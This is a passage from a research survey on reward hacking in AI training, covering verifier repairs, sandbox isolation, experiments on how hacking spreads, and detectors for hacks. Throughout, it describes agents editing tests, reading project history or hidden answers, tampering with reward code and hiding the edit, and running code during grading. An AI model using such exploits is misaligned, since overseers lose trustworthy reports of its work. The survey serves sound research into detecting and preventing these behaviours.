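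The ungated repair blocked more attacks than the gated one, but it cut the pass rate for honest attempts by 11 percentage points. Removing the checks from the loop had a similar effect on a larger scale. An ungated verifier looks secure partly because it rejects honest attempts along with attacks, and in training those rejected honest attempts would be false negatives.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because the full loop used more computation. It cost about $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the fixed bank. But the loop was already ahead of the gated repair against both kinds of attack after two rounds, when its hacker had made at most six attempts per task. The fixer may have had more chances to revise its work in those two rounds, so the extra searching may not explain the whole difference.

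A task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy shows what a fixed bank can miss. Both methods added tests that the agent couldn't replace. After the single repair using the fixed bank, those tests still relied on a comparison function that a submission could alter. The loop's hacker exploited this function in the repaired verifier, and the fixer then removed the dependency. Opus, which could see the code, later beat the fixed-bank version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

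Lu and colleagues' training experiments suggest that how many tasks each repair covers can matter more than when the repair is made. When they searched for exploits before training and repaired tasks one by one, they fixed only 9 of 256 tasks. Hacks then made up 37% of outputs over the run, about the same as with no repairs. When they copied each repair to similar tasks before training, they fixed 192, and hacks fell to 0.05% of outputs. When they made and copied repairs during training instead, they fixed all 256, and hacks made up 0.06% of outputs.

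Lu and colleagues built eight families of 32 tasks so that no single repair would secure them all. Tasks within a family shared the same kind of weakness, so six original repairs, copied to similar tasks, fixed 192 of the 256 tasks. When the repairs came before training, the policy barely exploited the 64 tasks that remained open. The team thinks that fixing the other tasks kept hacking too rare to take hold. This fits the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, in which training on problems where a wrong answer failed made wrong answers less common on other problems.

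### Isolating the verifier

Isolation is a different way to achieve completeness. The agent works in one sandbox, and the verifier runs in another that receives only specified files. If the agent replaces a system program or leaves a process running, it changes only its own sandbox. The developer doesn't have to list every form of tampering, because isolation blocks all tampering through a shared sandbox, including exploits nobody has thought of, as long as the boundary holds.

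On Terminal Bench, isolation alone cut Opus 5's success with documented exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% of attempts. When Zeng and colleagues ran 15 rounds of repairs without isolation, the rate was still 82.0%. Repairs and isolation together brought it down to 5.2%. Isolation works so well here because all eight documented exploits tamper with the environment that the agent and the verifier originally shared.

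It did little against attackers that could read the code. Opus's success rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%, and Sol's rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. These attackers could put the exploit in the files that the verifier accepts, so the defence also depends on which files are on that list. The first list was deliberately broad. When the fixer wasn't allowed to change it, Opus's final success rate with access to the code was 86.6%, compared with 63.1% when the fixer could change it.

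*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents with collective rewards, notes that a separate grading sandbox limits what a submission can do when it runs, "but not what it contains." It adds that grading on the server that holds the reference answers prevents the agent from interfering by tampering with its sandbox, but runs the agent's code next to the answers.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two hacks that earned full reward from isolated verifiers. In a theorem-proving task, the submitted files contained a setting that turned off part of the proof checker. In a data-matching task, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public site and converted them to the required format. Another agent did the data-matching task honestly and received the same reward.

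Zheng and colleagues analysed six standard isolation mechanisms. Running the verifier in a separate environment removed most weaknesses involving tampering or leaked information. None of the six helped when a verifier gave credit after a check had broken down, or when the tests didn't capture what the task required. Some requirements are also impossible to check from the available evidence. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

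Lu and colleagues measured the effect of weak tests using 32 programming tasks whose verifiers were already isolated but checked only two or three sample cases. Further isolation fixed none of them, and hacks averaged 22.3% of outputs during training. Some policies learned formulas that were right for the samples but wrong for other inputs. The team then compared accepted solutions on new inputs and used the disagreements to write more tests, which reduced hacking to 2.1%.

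## Training experiments on how hacking spreads to new exploits

Lu and colleagues' policy went from no observed hacks to hacking most of the time. Researchers often say in such cases that hacking has generalised, which can mean two things. A model may become more willing to hack, and use tricks it already knew on more tasks. It may also learn to find new kinds of exploit. Greater willingness makes the existing gaps in a probe suite more harmful, but new exploits are a harder problem for the developer because tests of the starting model wouldn't have revealed them.

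### Thirteen exploits to learn from and thirteen held out

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment that separates the two fairly well. The group built a test environment called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own exploitable verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a rewarded solution is correct. The easiest exploit needs only a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the verifier computes the expected answers from inputs that the submitted code can alter. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

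The team fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, so the models learned by imitation rather than from reward. It then tested them on the other 13 types. These are the approximate results for the two most informative models.

| Model | Held-out exploits found when asked to hack | Held-out exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | under 5% |

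The first column mainly measures ability rather than willingness, because the models were asked to hack. The two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them unprompted.

Even the 35% came mostly from the models becoming more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, rather than from new ability. There were exceptions, such as a type the team calls mock functionality replacement, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore learn a lot by asking the starting model to hack and recording what it finds, though the list would have gaps. The hints probably made the exploits easier to find than they would be in an ordinary task. The result also depends on how different the two groups of 13 are, since a held-out type may share a weakness with one in the training set.

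EleutherAI had first tried to produce hacking with reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the feedback, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. The fine-tuning results therefore show how models behave after imitating hacks, and the models may not have learned the same behavior from reward alone.

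### Earlier experiments

Older studies mostly measured a model's willingness to use new exploits rather than its ability to find them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering the user to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. The exploit was new to the trained model, but finding it took little ability because the code was in plain view.

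*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and co-authors, fine-tuned models to imitate more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then cheated in new settings.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported training a model on a mixture of documents, 1% of which described hacks that worked in environments from the company's production training. They then trained the model in those environments with reinforcement learning. It hacked in under 1% of attempts at first, but hacking became common as training continued. The model also began to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code for safety research. Because the documents had described the hacks, the study couldn't show whether the model would have discovered them on its own. It measured how hacking spread to other misbehaviour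 rather than to new exploits.

### A small share of cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating examples that nobody had planted. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that tests the answer, so it can also earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the test. A hidden check tests whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

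Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked examples from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept (roughly 190) were hacks. The filter couldn't remove these because it used the test they exploited. A hack that a test misses can therefore spread to another model through its training data.

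Two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The team then gave the worked examples to the models that had not. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then hacked in 80–90% of outputs at their peak, while two smaller models stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the team repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating examples, hacking stayed near zero.

A model that resisted hacking after training on a small number of hacks could still learn to hack. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of worked examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models whose hacking rate had stayed below 20%, ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three cases. A higher proportion of hacks only made it start sooner.

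The examples may also have influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reward alone, changed the puzzle in all of its hacks. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. Each run ended up with almost all its hacks using one exploit, so a developer who watched only one run would have learned of only one of the two weaknesses.

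The team then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% after for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after training on the worked examples and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. These hacks stored the answers to the visible tests, whereas the cheating examples had mainly tampered with the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique.

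This finding is again about willingness, since the models sometimes stored answers before any training and doing so takes little skill. The change of technique also results partly from how hacks were measured, because the language model that labelled them checked only for copied or fixed answers. Still, a probe suite limited to the exploits from the puzzle would have given no protection on HumanEval.

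### Leaky tests and honest mistakes

Other experiments keep the model the same and vary the verifier. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. In one condition the model earned reward by passing these original tests, and in the other by passing the extra tests from MBPP+, a later project that generated about 105 more per problem. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps per condition, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

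The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but did little measurable harm. Models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded solutions both early in training and at the end, and they did not increase when Zhang doubled the length of training.

These false positives look like honest mistakes. The untrained model already made most of the same errors, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and found that only 48% contained code that was definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed the extra tests for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about willingness or ability to hack. It shows that a verifier can accept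 many wrong answers without teaching a small model to produce more of them, which fits the theory that the hacked share of accepted answers need not grow.

Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well where the reward would be wrong. On problems it had flagged, 46% of rewarded solutions were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Two other small models gave similar results. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives.

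Verifier flaws can do much more harm than this. Abrich cites an anonymous 2026 paper, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive cut true capability by 7 points. This is compatible with Zhang's result because the tasks were agentic and the flaws were deliberate. A result for only one share of flawed verifiers can't show how the harm grows as that share increases.

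A more accurate verifier can reduce hacking without ending it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models that judge answers against a checklist. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of verdicts and the stronger one on 92%. Gupta and Joshi report that during medical training with the weaker judge, the share of newly credited checklist items that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, this share did not trend upward, but some of the new credit was wrong throughout training.

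### Renaming the objects

Some verifiers can rule out a whole family of hacks without listing each one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the labels. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern by stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on.

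Their alternative, isomorphic perturbation testing, runs the same answer on a copy of the puzzle with every train and car renamed. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while that score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. No one had given the model trained with the ordinary verifier examples of the shortcut, so it found the exploit through reward.

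The team also found the shortcut in several released models. GPT-5 mini used it on none of 1,000 puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, on 32 at the medium setting and on more than 80 at the highest. Some answers disguised the list by starting like a general rule and then naming individual cars. Renaming defeats both forms, but a probe suite with only the plain list might have led a developer to block that form and miss the disguised one.

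The test changes names but leaves attributes such as colour alone, so its protection is limited. A model could identify each train by its own combination of attributes and join these descriptions into one long rule. That rule would also pass on the renamed puzzle, though it might be useless for a new train.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

A verifier can be accurate on fixed outputs and still fail in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. It did well on fixed outputs, but when the researchers used it as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it and training collapsed. The same model without the fine-tuning did not cause this instability.

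*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains such cases by considering the policy as well as the verifier. For each known trick, the paper estimates how often the starting policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the trick's exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per step. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and succeeds half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1. A trick that appears in 0.3% of responses and succeeds 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The first should therefore take hold sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

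Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of tricks that earlier work had found to fool language-model judges, such as a lone bracket, an opening phrase with no work after it, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no exploit took hold in 300 steps of ordinary training. The team therefore added the tricks to the policy's fine-tuning data in varying amounts.

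An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The team then did ten more runs, recording its predictions before training. In four of these, a rule blocked one trick, and in the other six, the fine-tuning data contained only two tricks. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted the first exploit to take hold.

| Runs | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's frequency of use alone |
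|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with an exploit | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| One trick blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Two tricks planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The team designed the last ten runs to make the measures disagree, so the main runs are the fairer comparison. Even in those, the acceptance rate, which an ordinary probe suite measures, identified the right exploit only half the time.

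The same reasoning helps explain the puzzle of the fine-tuned checker, which accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three attempts and the original in one of three.

The team simulated repairs to the verifier by blocking individual tricks. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit won as before. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, and another exploit took its place, appearing only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Repairing the weakness with the highest acceptance rate may therefore have no benefit, and even repairing the one behind the winning exploit may delay hacking only briefly.

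The model learned exploits only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. An accepted hack is often the only rewarded response to such a problem, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one. In theory, too, missed hacks matter most where the model rarely succeeds honestly.

No trick with an exposure below 1.92, or about 0.75% of responses, took hold in the main runs. Tricks below that level could still take hold in longer training, because the number of steps an exploit needed was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. If this continues to hold, a trick with a tenth of the exposure would need about ten times as many steps. Exposure predicts only the first exploit to take hold. In three of the runs with two planted tricks, the second one, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first.

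### Probes scored against an exact answer

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes experiments in which researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. Each rule set in their task allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out which features decide each verdict. The model must name those features, and its true score falls if it leaves some out or adds irrelevant ones.

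The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and tested them on a grid of probes before training. The probes included precise explanations, incomplete ones, and padded ones that named every feature. The researchers used the results to calculate each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The table shows some of the results, with two numbers where there were two runs. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

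| What the verifier rewards | Selection error on the probes | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact features (control) | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right features, but it confuses some related ones | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Relevant features, with no penalty for others | 13% | 0.692 |
| Any set of features that is enough to settle the verdict | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| The right verdict, whatever the features | 50% | 0.714 |

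The verifier in the fourth row can't detect padding, because naming every feature is always enough to settle the verdict. The model learned to pad, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The third verifier couldn't detect padding either, and training with it led to the same hack.

The verifier that checked only the verdict had the worst selection error but did less damage. Nearly every response got the verdict right and earned full reward, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards were all equal and the model had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore predicted outcomes by combining the selection error with two other measurements: whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, and how often all the rewards in a group were equal. Together these predicted the kind of outcome, such as padding or a lack of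 learning, but not its size. The verifier in the fourth row lowered the model's true score by about 0.22 points in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replications on different software. None of the several explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

Padding was already among the probes, so this too was a prediction about a known exploit. But the exact score, unlike a list of known hacks, can also help detect harmful exploits that nobody has thought of. If the model had found one, its true score would have fallen, and the researchers would have known to look for the cause.

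### Counting exploits that the suite lacked

None of these studies scored a probe suite before training and then counted the exploits the suite lacked. Lyu and colleagues counted exploits only from their 14 families, and note that larger policies may find others. Zhang counted every wrong program that earned reward, but not how many new kinds of exploit appeared. In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a policy will trigger exploitable errors, but they say nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

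*Gaia2* describes both parts of such an experiment, but it doesn't make clear which came first. One part is the tests of the verifier on altered action sequences, and the other is an agent that fooled the verifier during training with complex code. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where a correct run needs only one action that changes anything. If the tests came first, this would be a documented case of a suite missing a new kind of exploit. But the paper uses the exploit to show why verifiers need testing, so the tests may have come later. The publication dates don't settle the order, because *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the software behind the benchmark, also describes the tests alongside an example of hacking.

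*ARE* warns that the altered sequences may not resemble anything a real agent would do, so the developers also checked the verifier on 450 runs by agents using various models. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But those agents were trying to do the tasks and were not being trained against the verifier.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports the kind of counts that the missing experiment would need. While building their training system, the developers identified three shortcuts that agents took. Agents read the project's stored history in 4.6–20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4–19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. In a further 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the reference fix, so the reward didn't depend on the agent's work. A probe that submitted no work would probably have exposed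 this grader fault before training. To learn how many of the three shortcuts a probe suite would have predicted, the developers would have had to choose its probes before seeing what the agents did.

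## Exploits found in practice and detectors tested on unfamiliar ones

Researchers can also compare a list of exploits with what agents have done on public benchmarks, and they now have thousands of recorded runs that contain hacks. However, they have often defined their categories after seeing the hacks, and they can count only the hacks that somebody noticed.

### Hacks that did not fit the list

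Zheng and colleagues, whose BenchShield system looks for ways to earn undeserved reward on a benchmark, studied 456 agent runs chosen from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Three annotators reviewed every run and found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). These 314 runs contained 419 episodes, counting repeated tries at the same trick once. The 69% doesn't estimate how often agents hack, because the team selected the runs and some came from agents that had been asked to cheat.

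For each episode, the annotators looked for the condition that made it possible, such as an exposed answer or a protected file the agent could edit. In 43% of cases, none of the conditions on their list fitted. About half of the notes on these cases describe attempts that relied on a weakness the verifier did not have. A probe suite doesn't need to cover such attempts, because they earn nothing.

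About another fifth of the notes describe a real pattern missing from the list, in which the verifier opened the agent's submission in a file format that can run code as it loads, so the agent's code ran during grading. This pattern accounts for roughly 9% of all cases. If every remaining unclassified case also involved a real weakness, the share outside the list would be about 22%. The true share for these runs is probably between 9% and 22%, though a list with broader or narrower conditions would have given a different figure.

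In 110 of the 419 episodes, the agent got in through one weakness and obtained the reward through another, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. The most common combinations began with the agent gaining control of something the verifier trusted. The reward then came either from a source the agent could influence (24 episodes) or from a verifier that treated a crash or other failure as a pass (21 episodes). A developer who probes each kind of weakness separately may not test these combinations.

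Agents usually did some honest work before trying to cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%. Probes made by altering a finished solution may therefore look quite different from the runs in which hacks occur.

### Broad classes and particular exploits

BenchShield sorts weaknesses into seven classes. The team suggests that the missing pattern, code that runs during grading, belongs with an existing class for improper transfers from the agent to the verifier. Another class covers any case where the accepted evidence doesn't mean what the benchmark's designers intended. Almost any hack could fit a class that broad, including one nobody had predicted.

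To measure how much difference this makes, Zheng and colleagues gave BenchShield and an older scanner, BenchJack, each task's files and checked which of the weaknesses used in the recorded hacks each could find. A finding could match the broad class of weakness or, more strictly, the particular channel the agent had used. The table gives the share found in at least one of five trials.

| Benchmark | BenchJack, class | BenchJack, channel | BenchShield, class | BenchShield, channel |
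|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 60% | 27% | 93% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 56% | 100% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 48% | 16% | 80% | 43% |

On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield identified the right class for 80% of the weaknesses but the right channel for only 43%. The scan therefore looks almost twice as complete when measured by class as when measured by channel. Scores on ClawsBench are high partly because its twelve tasks are variants of one environment.

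BenchJack matches tasks against a fixed catalogue of patterns, and its coverage was worst on the most varied benchmark. The comparison somewhat understates what BenchJack can do, because the team turned off its ability to generate exploits and translated its findings into BenchShield's classes. In one of the SkillsBench weaknesses, the agent escaped through the software that controls the sandbox. No task file mentions that software, so neither scanner could have found the weakness in the task files.

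### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

Developers can also look for hacks after a run, using a language model that reads the record and estimates the probability of cheating. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets to test such detectors. The result has 92,761 rows, of which 66,760 are multiple-choice questions, and six categories:

- gaming the style of an output, for example by padding it
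- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- gaming the evaluation, for example with stored answers
- exploiting the environment
- tampering with the code that computes the reward
- deception

Quan and colleagues derived these categories from the datasets, so the datasets should be expected to fit them. After the experiments, they added two datasets, including the Terminal Wrench audit of terminal benchmarks, which provide a small test of the scheme. They mapped the hacks in these datasets to the existing categories but used several subcategories missing from the original description, such as keyword stuffing and loopholes in the specification. They also classified hollow implementations, Terminal Wrench's largest family, as stored answers, although a program with no real logic doesn't have to store any answers. The six categories could accommodate the new hacks, but that doesn't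 mean anyone could have used the categories to write the right probes in advance.

The main experiments used 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Without special training, the best of six models scored 0.962. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, scored 0.817 and flagged 35% of the clean examples.

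These averages combine very different results. Among the models that completed every test, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long runs with tools, than on the other four datasets. The share of hacks they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE differ from the rest in length, format and type of hack, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but they most resemble the work of real agents.

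Differences between categories are hard to separate from differences between datasets. The same four models were 98–100% accurate on reward tampering, but all 334 examples came from Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which models rewrote the test, so this result applies to one task with one main exploit. On environment exploitation, the models were 54–72% accurate, based on at most 43 examples.

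The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth to measure its performance on an unfamiliar source. They held out each dataset in turn, with three runs each time.

| Dataset left out of training | Contents | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | code problems and literary questions | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | agent runs on software and research tasks | 0.881 | 0.937 |
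| Countdown-Code | arithmetic puzzles with an editable test | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | coding runs with simulated tools | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski | computing problems with an exposed answer file | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | short tasks that state how they will be scored | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Training on other sources helped in five cases, but the detector became much worse on School of Reward Hacks. That is the largest dataset, so leaving it out gave the model the fewest training examples, which may explain part of the drop. Training also made the detector far more confident in some of its errors. A developer who saw only the average, which rose from 0.859 to 0.895, would have missed both problems.

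Countdown-Code comes closest to a test on a new family of exploits, because no other dataset in the experiment contains examples labelled as reward tampering. The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already scored 0.969. TRACE also includes hacks that modify tests, which are much the same as the test rewriting in Countdown-Code, though Quan and colleagues label them as evaluation gaming.

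The team made sure that no identical prompt appeared in both training and test data. This doesn't rule out paraphrased prompts, similar tasks or examples that the model saw during its original training. The detectors failed when the format changed. Training on open-ended examples raised AUROC on new open-ended examples to 0.997 but lowered it on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445.

The examples are also a biased sample. In four of the six datasets, the hacks came from models that researchers had prompted to cheat. A detector can do well on hacks that people thought to request and still miss ones that a policy discovers through reward.

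### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three detection methods on the same submissions from coding agents. The agents received 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and some of the test cases, and they could edit both the script and the test cases. The agents, all from 2025, were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

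The team held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests. They also checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked language models to judge its final code. People then reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

| Method | What it missed | What it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | shortcuts that happened to pass every test, and an edited test script beside a correct solution | honest solutions that were slow or failed on an unusual case |
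| File-edit check | answers stored in the solution itself | test scripts that Gemini deleted after passing |
| Model judge (GPT-5) | two submissions for a problem with a faulty test | an honest solution with an adjustable setting, among others |

In three cases, Claude's code worked for many inputs but not in general, and still passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues call such code a heuristic solution and don't count it as reward hacking, but a verifier using those tests would have given it full reward. The GPT-5 judge flagged 4.5% of Claude's runs, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included, so the definition of a hack affects the result more than the choice among the better judges does.

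Hidden tests also fail to detect cheating when the attempt is unsuccessful. On three problems, Claude stored answers to only some of the visible tests and did not pass even those. The verifier rejected the work, so the cheating had little effect on reward, but a researcher who looks only at successful submissions would undercount attempts to cheat.

On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the GPT-5 judge had one false alarm and no known misses. But the judge was given only the final code, so it could not have detected Gemini's edit to the test script. The judges' instructions also listed the kinds of cheating to look for, and people checked only a few of the submissions that no method had flagged. A new kind of hack that all three methods missed would probably not have been counted.

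### What planted exploits can measure

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting an exploit and recording which agents use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. The file system contained the solution, source code with a deliberate bug or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. A program could then detect with certainty whether the agent had read or used the planted material, but not whether it did so to cheat or out of curiosity.

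This design is good for comparing models or changing one condition at a time. For example, most models hacked more as the games became harder. But a model's behaviour with one exploit poorly predicted its behaviour with another. Gemma 4 never accessed the hidden solutions or the opponent's instructions, yet it exploited the deliberate bugs in 36% of trials. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trials and the hidden solutions in 10%.

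The method provides little information about exploits that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues assume that the original game has no bugs. They also report how often each model wins without hacking, but they count only the use of planted exploits as hacking, so a win through an unplanned bug would be recorded as honest.

A hidden measure of real performance gives more protection. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in data that agents had to model. In one task, the training data and the public test data came from the same users or devices, so an agent could look up each one's typical value instead of predicting it. A hidden test used new users or devices, so looking up past values was useless. An unplanned trick that raised only the public score would also have produced a gap between the two scores.

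Seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs, but the rate ranged from 82.5% on the task with shared users or devices to 16.3% on the task with random labels and nothing to learn. Telling agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. These figures measure how willing agents are to take three known shortcuts. A developer can't use them to estimate how many other shortcuts exist or how often agents would find them.

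When exploits arise naturally, detection is again a problem. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on realistic tasks with no planted exploits and used fixed rules to sort suspicious actions into six categories. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed hacks. By the rule of three, however, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could contain one, close to the 6.5% of runs that the rules flagged. Thaman therefore treats the rates as lower bounds and warns that the rules may miss new exploits.

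The same caution applies to repairs. Securing the environment cut the measured rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. If some agents had switched to a trick that the rules didn't recognise, the repair would have looked more successful than it was.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour first and decide afterwards whether it is cheating. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on one benchmark. It works in four steps:

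1. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. The tool places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of the chosen group's.
4. A person inspects the areas where the chosen group stands out.

The tool revealed a previously unknown weakness in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. The original code was still in each project's stored history, and MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually active in that history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each.

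The weakness was new for Commit0, but researchers had already reported agents on SWE-bench copying fixes from the project history. A probe that tried this on Commit0 would have exposed the problem, so in this case the developers only needed to apply a known test to another benchmark.

Information about an exploit also affects what a model judge detects. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the project history, the judge classified this as a routine step. It identified the problem only after it was given a report of the exploit.

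But adding examples to a judge's instructions can make the judge worse. Six examples of hacks found with Hodoscope raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini from 0.619 to 0.684 on a set of impossible coding tasks, but lowered that of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of hacks with the examples, down from 86% without them. The team suggests that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks, much as Du and colleagues suspected that concrete mutants had narrowed their GPU tests.

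Hodoscope can save a reviewer a lot of time. On three benchmarks, reviewing actions in the order it suggested turned up the first confirmed hack within four actions on average, compared with 6, 29 and 91 actions in random order. These tests used fixed rules to recognise hacks the researchers already knew about, so they don't show how quickly a reviewer would recognise a new one.

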